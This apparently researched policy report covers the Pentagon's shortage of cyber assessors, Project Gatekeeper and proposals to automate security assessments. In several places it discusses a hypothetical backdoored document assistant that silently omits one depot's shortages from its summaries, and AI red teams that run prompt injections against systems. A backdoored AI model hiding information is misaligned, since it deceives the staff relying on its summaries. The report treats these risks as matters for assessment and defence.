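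An assessor trained in machine learning would know that the scanner's published results cover only smaller models and are best for backdoors that produce a fixed response. She would therefore write that the scan is weak evidence against a backdoor that makes the assistant omit one depot's shortages from its summaries. The authorizing official might still approve the assistant, but would probably insist that staff check its summaries.

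Another core task is to analyze the risk whenever a system undergoes a major change. Suppose the contractor compresses the weights from two bytes each to one, so that the model fits on two GPUs instead of four, and calls this a storage optimization in the change request. Because the accounts, open ports and libraries stay the same, an assessor trained in networks and access control could reasonably class the change as minor and do nothing more than record the new hash.

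But an assessor who knew that compression can change a model's answers would ask the contractor to repeat the 500 test questions. The assessor would check quantities and part numbers most closely, because a small change in either can send the wrong parts to a depot.

In both cases the first assessor's paperwork would be complete. Carroll calls this "compliance theater", in which people complete the checklist without identifying or understanding the risks. She reports that assessors already ask cloud programs for hardware documents that make no sense for a cloud service, and that some struggle to understand containers. These are practitioners' accounts and don't measure how common the problem is. But containers are an older and much simpler technology than large language models, so assessors are unlikely to be better prepared for the models.

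### The new training requirements

Gorak also announced that AI would be "a fundamental requirement in training" for every cybersecurity role, which should include assessors. Vincent's report gives no syllabus, number of hours or start date. A course on using a chatbot or recognizing AI-written phishing emails would fit Gorak's description but wouldn't help an assessor interpret a backdoor scan.

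Gorak's plans for hiring may do more. He wants to test candidates on the tasks of the job in a cyber range, a simulated practice network, instead of relying on their degrees or years of experience. They would have a strict time limit and could use AI. For an assessor's post, the department could give candidates the clean backdoor scan and the compression request, and ask for a residual-risk statement on each. The department would also learn roughly how many applicants have the necessary skills.

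Section 1515 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), gives the department until December 18, 2026 to add the cybersecurity challenges of AI to its mandatory training. This training has to be basic because it is for all members of the armed forces and all civilian employees.

Training for assessors fits better in the AI security policy that Section 1512 requires than in the Cyber Awareness Challenge, the obvious place for the new material. The Challenge is a yearly course for everyone who uses the department's networks, and DoD's workforce bulletin notes that returning users can skip a module if they pass a knowledge check. The course could still help prevent spills, for example by teaching a clerk not to paste Secret text into a public chatbot.

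### Cuts at the operational test office

While the department was short of cyber staff, it also cut the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether the military services test new weapons realistically and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times (2025) put its previous staff at 94, so the order removed about half. Hegseth justified the cut by citing a review that had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

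Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes larger cuts from a GAO review. Authorized civilian posts at the oversight office fell from 126 to 30, while the programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173. The two sets of figures are compatible because an authorized post can be vacant. The cuts left roughly one authorized civilian post for every six programs, down from one for every two.

The letter also mentions staff who had been given more programs, programs in unfamiliar areas of warfare, or both. For about two months, they could not access the test data an outside research institute managed for them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) attributes the shorter list of programs to several factors, so the staff cuts may explain only part of it.

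Former officials in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought that the cuts might make the office's second opinions worse but might not reduce safety. GAO saw a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", though it did not point to a weapon that had failed because of the cuts.

The document assistant is far too small for the office's list, so the office would almost certainly never have examined it. But the office wrote the department's 2024 manual on testing AI, and it now has fewer people to extend that guidance to generative AI.

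### Project Gatekeeper

The Army is trying to automate more of the work. Its Project Gatekeeper, which went live on October 23, 2026, lets software companies test their code against the Army's security standards and get results almost immediately. Companies can use it before they bid for a contract. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Chiulli, now the Army's acting chief information officer, as wanting companies to get a "green check mark" within minutes. Companies need a military smart card to log in, but the Army plans to open the service to the wider public.

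For the document assistant, the contractor could learn about the flawed PDF library months before an assessor arrives. Automation suits this check because looking up a library's known flaws doesn't require an expert in machine learning. It should also give assessors better packages to start from. David Wright, chief architect at the Army's Software and Innovation Center, says the aim is to make the process more accessible without lessening the security requirements.

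A green check mark could still mislead people. Gatekeeper tests code, and Mitchell doesn't describe any test of a model's weights or answers. If Gatekeeper has no such test, the assistant could pass even with a backdoored model. A company that can repeat the test as often as it likes might also change its code until the warnings disappear, without fixing the underlying weakness.

The Army plans to add frontier models, the most capable AI models available, but has not said which ones. The models are supposed to strengthen the existing security tools, combine the tools' reports, and help decide which flaws to fix first. Setting priorities involves the most judgment. If a model sorting the assistant's 412 vulnerability matches wrongly classifies a flaw in the PDF library as one an attacker can't reach, the flaw may end up near the bottom of a list that few people read to the end.

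### Carroll's proposals

Carroll would go further than the Army. She makes five proposals and rates how hard each would be for policymakers:

| Proposal | How it could ease the shortage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish what each authorizing official may approve and which controls matter most | Programs can find an official who understands their technology | Easy |
| Require evidence in one machine-readable format | Assessors don't have to know every tool | Medium |
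| Pay for AI red teams that attack systems continuously | Scarce human specialists have less to do by hand | Hard |
| Try AI agents that collect assessments from other organizations | Staff no longer copy old reports by hand | Hard |
| Presume that one official's approval is valid elsewhere, except for listed high-risk systems | Officials repeat fewer assessments | Easy |

The machine-readable format would be the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A program could then read the assistant's list of controls directly and flag any control that lacked evidence, whichever tools the contractor had used.

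The most ambitious idea is to use AI red teams. Once a system met its critical controls, AI agents would keep attacking it for as long as it ran, and assessors would retrain to supervise the agents instead of checking the remaining controls one by one. One advantage for the document assistant is that the agents could try thousands of prompt injections overnight.

On a Secret network, though, the attacking agent would need its own hardware and authorization, and its records would describe every weakness it found. Carroll has a similar worry about the agents that would collect assessments, because they would put vulnerability data from across the government in one place. She wants trials on low-impact, unclassified systems first and would permanently exclude nuclear command systems.

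The last proposal looks riskier than its "easy" rating suggests. Under this rule, the Air Force's authorization for NIPRGPT would presumably have applied on Army networks too, despite the Army's doubts about how the chatbot handled sensitive data. Carroll relies on the AI red teams to catch problems after approval, so the department should find out how well those teams work before it adopts the rule.

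### Measuring an AI assessor

Carroll names accuracy as a risk of using AI in assessments but does not measure it, and Mitchell reports no error rates for Gatekeeper. The choice of model could matter a great deal, as it did for the DITTO file scanner. Any accuracy figure for Gatekeeper would therefore apply only to the model and version tested, and the Army should measure accuracy again whenever it changes either.

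An office could measure the AI's accuracy by planting known faults, say 60, in a copy of the document assistant. These might include an altered chat template, an address that needs no password, or a service account with too many permissions. Staff would then count how many faults the AI found and how many alarms it raised about parts that nobody had altered. Even if it found all 60, its miss rate on faults of that kind could still be as high as about 5 percent, by the rule of three.

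Human assessors should examine the same copy, so that the AI is compared fairly with the people who do the job now. If they find 35 of the 60 faults, an AI that finds 50 is a clear improvement even though it misses 10. The office should also look at which faults the assessors and the AI each missed. An AI that found every open port but overlooked the altered template would save time without easing the shortage of machine-learning skills.

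### How much to automate

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, favors technology over headcount. In *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says* (Graham, 2026), she argues for using the department's skilled people "in a much more effective way". The shortage supports her view, because a department that is missing 24,000 people can't expect to fill the gap with specialists whom private companies also want.

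Carroll's stronger argument is that authorizing officials already accept the risk that critics fear from AI. An official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, and often takes a complete, familiar-looking package as a sign of good security. Software that tests each system daily could easily do better, even if it makes mistakes.

The case for trained people rests on the last step of the assessment, judging how much the remaining risk matters. Carroll says this takes knowledge of threats, software and the mission, and that few people have all three. She also expects some staff to need deep technical knowledge to check the AI's output, because otherwise they may just trust it (automation bias). GAO's findings about the test office offer some support, suggesting that oversight suffers when staff are assigned programs outside their expertise.

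Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*, reports that Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who directs the Defense Information Systems Agency, wants both automation and training. Stanton believes the department must automate configuration changes and use AI agents in cyber defense to keep pace with its adversaries. But he also says that giving a command a complex new network without training its operators, and expecting them to run it properly, "is a dream". He was talking about running networks, but his point probably applies to assessing them too.

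Automation alone won't solve the shortage. Suppose an assessment team has ten people, one of whom understands machine learning, and each AI system needs seven days of routine checks and three days of work on the model. At 200 working days a year, the nine other assessors could do the routine checks for 257 systems, but the expert could do the model work for only 66. Even if every routine check were automated, the team could still assess only 66 systems a year. If it then trained two of the nine to do the model work, it could assess 200.

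The department should therefore automate the routine checks quickly and spend much of the time it saves on training assessors. AI may soon be able to do the work on the model as well, and the planted-fault test would show when it can. Until then, an AI could draft the residual-risk statement for the document assistant, but a trained assessor should check it against the evidence before it goes to the authorizing official.
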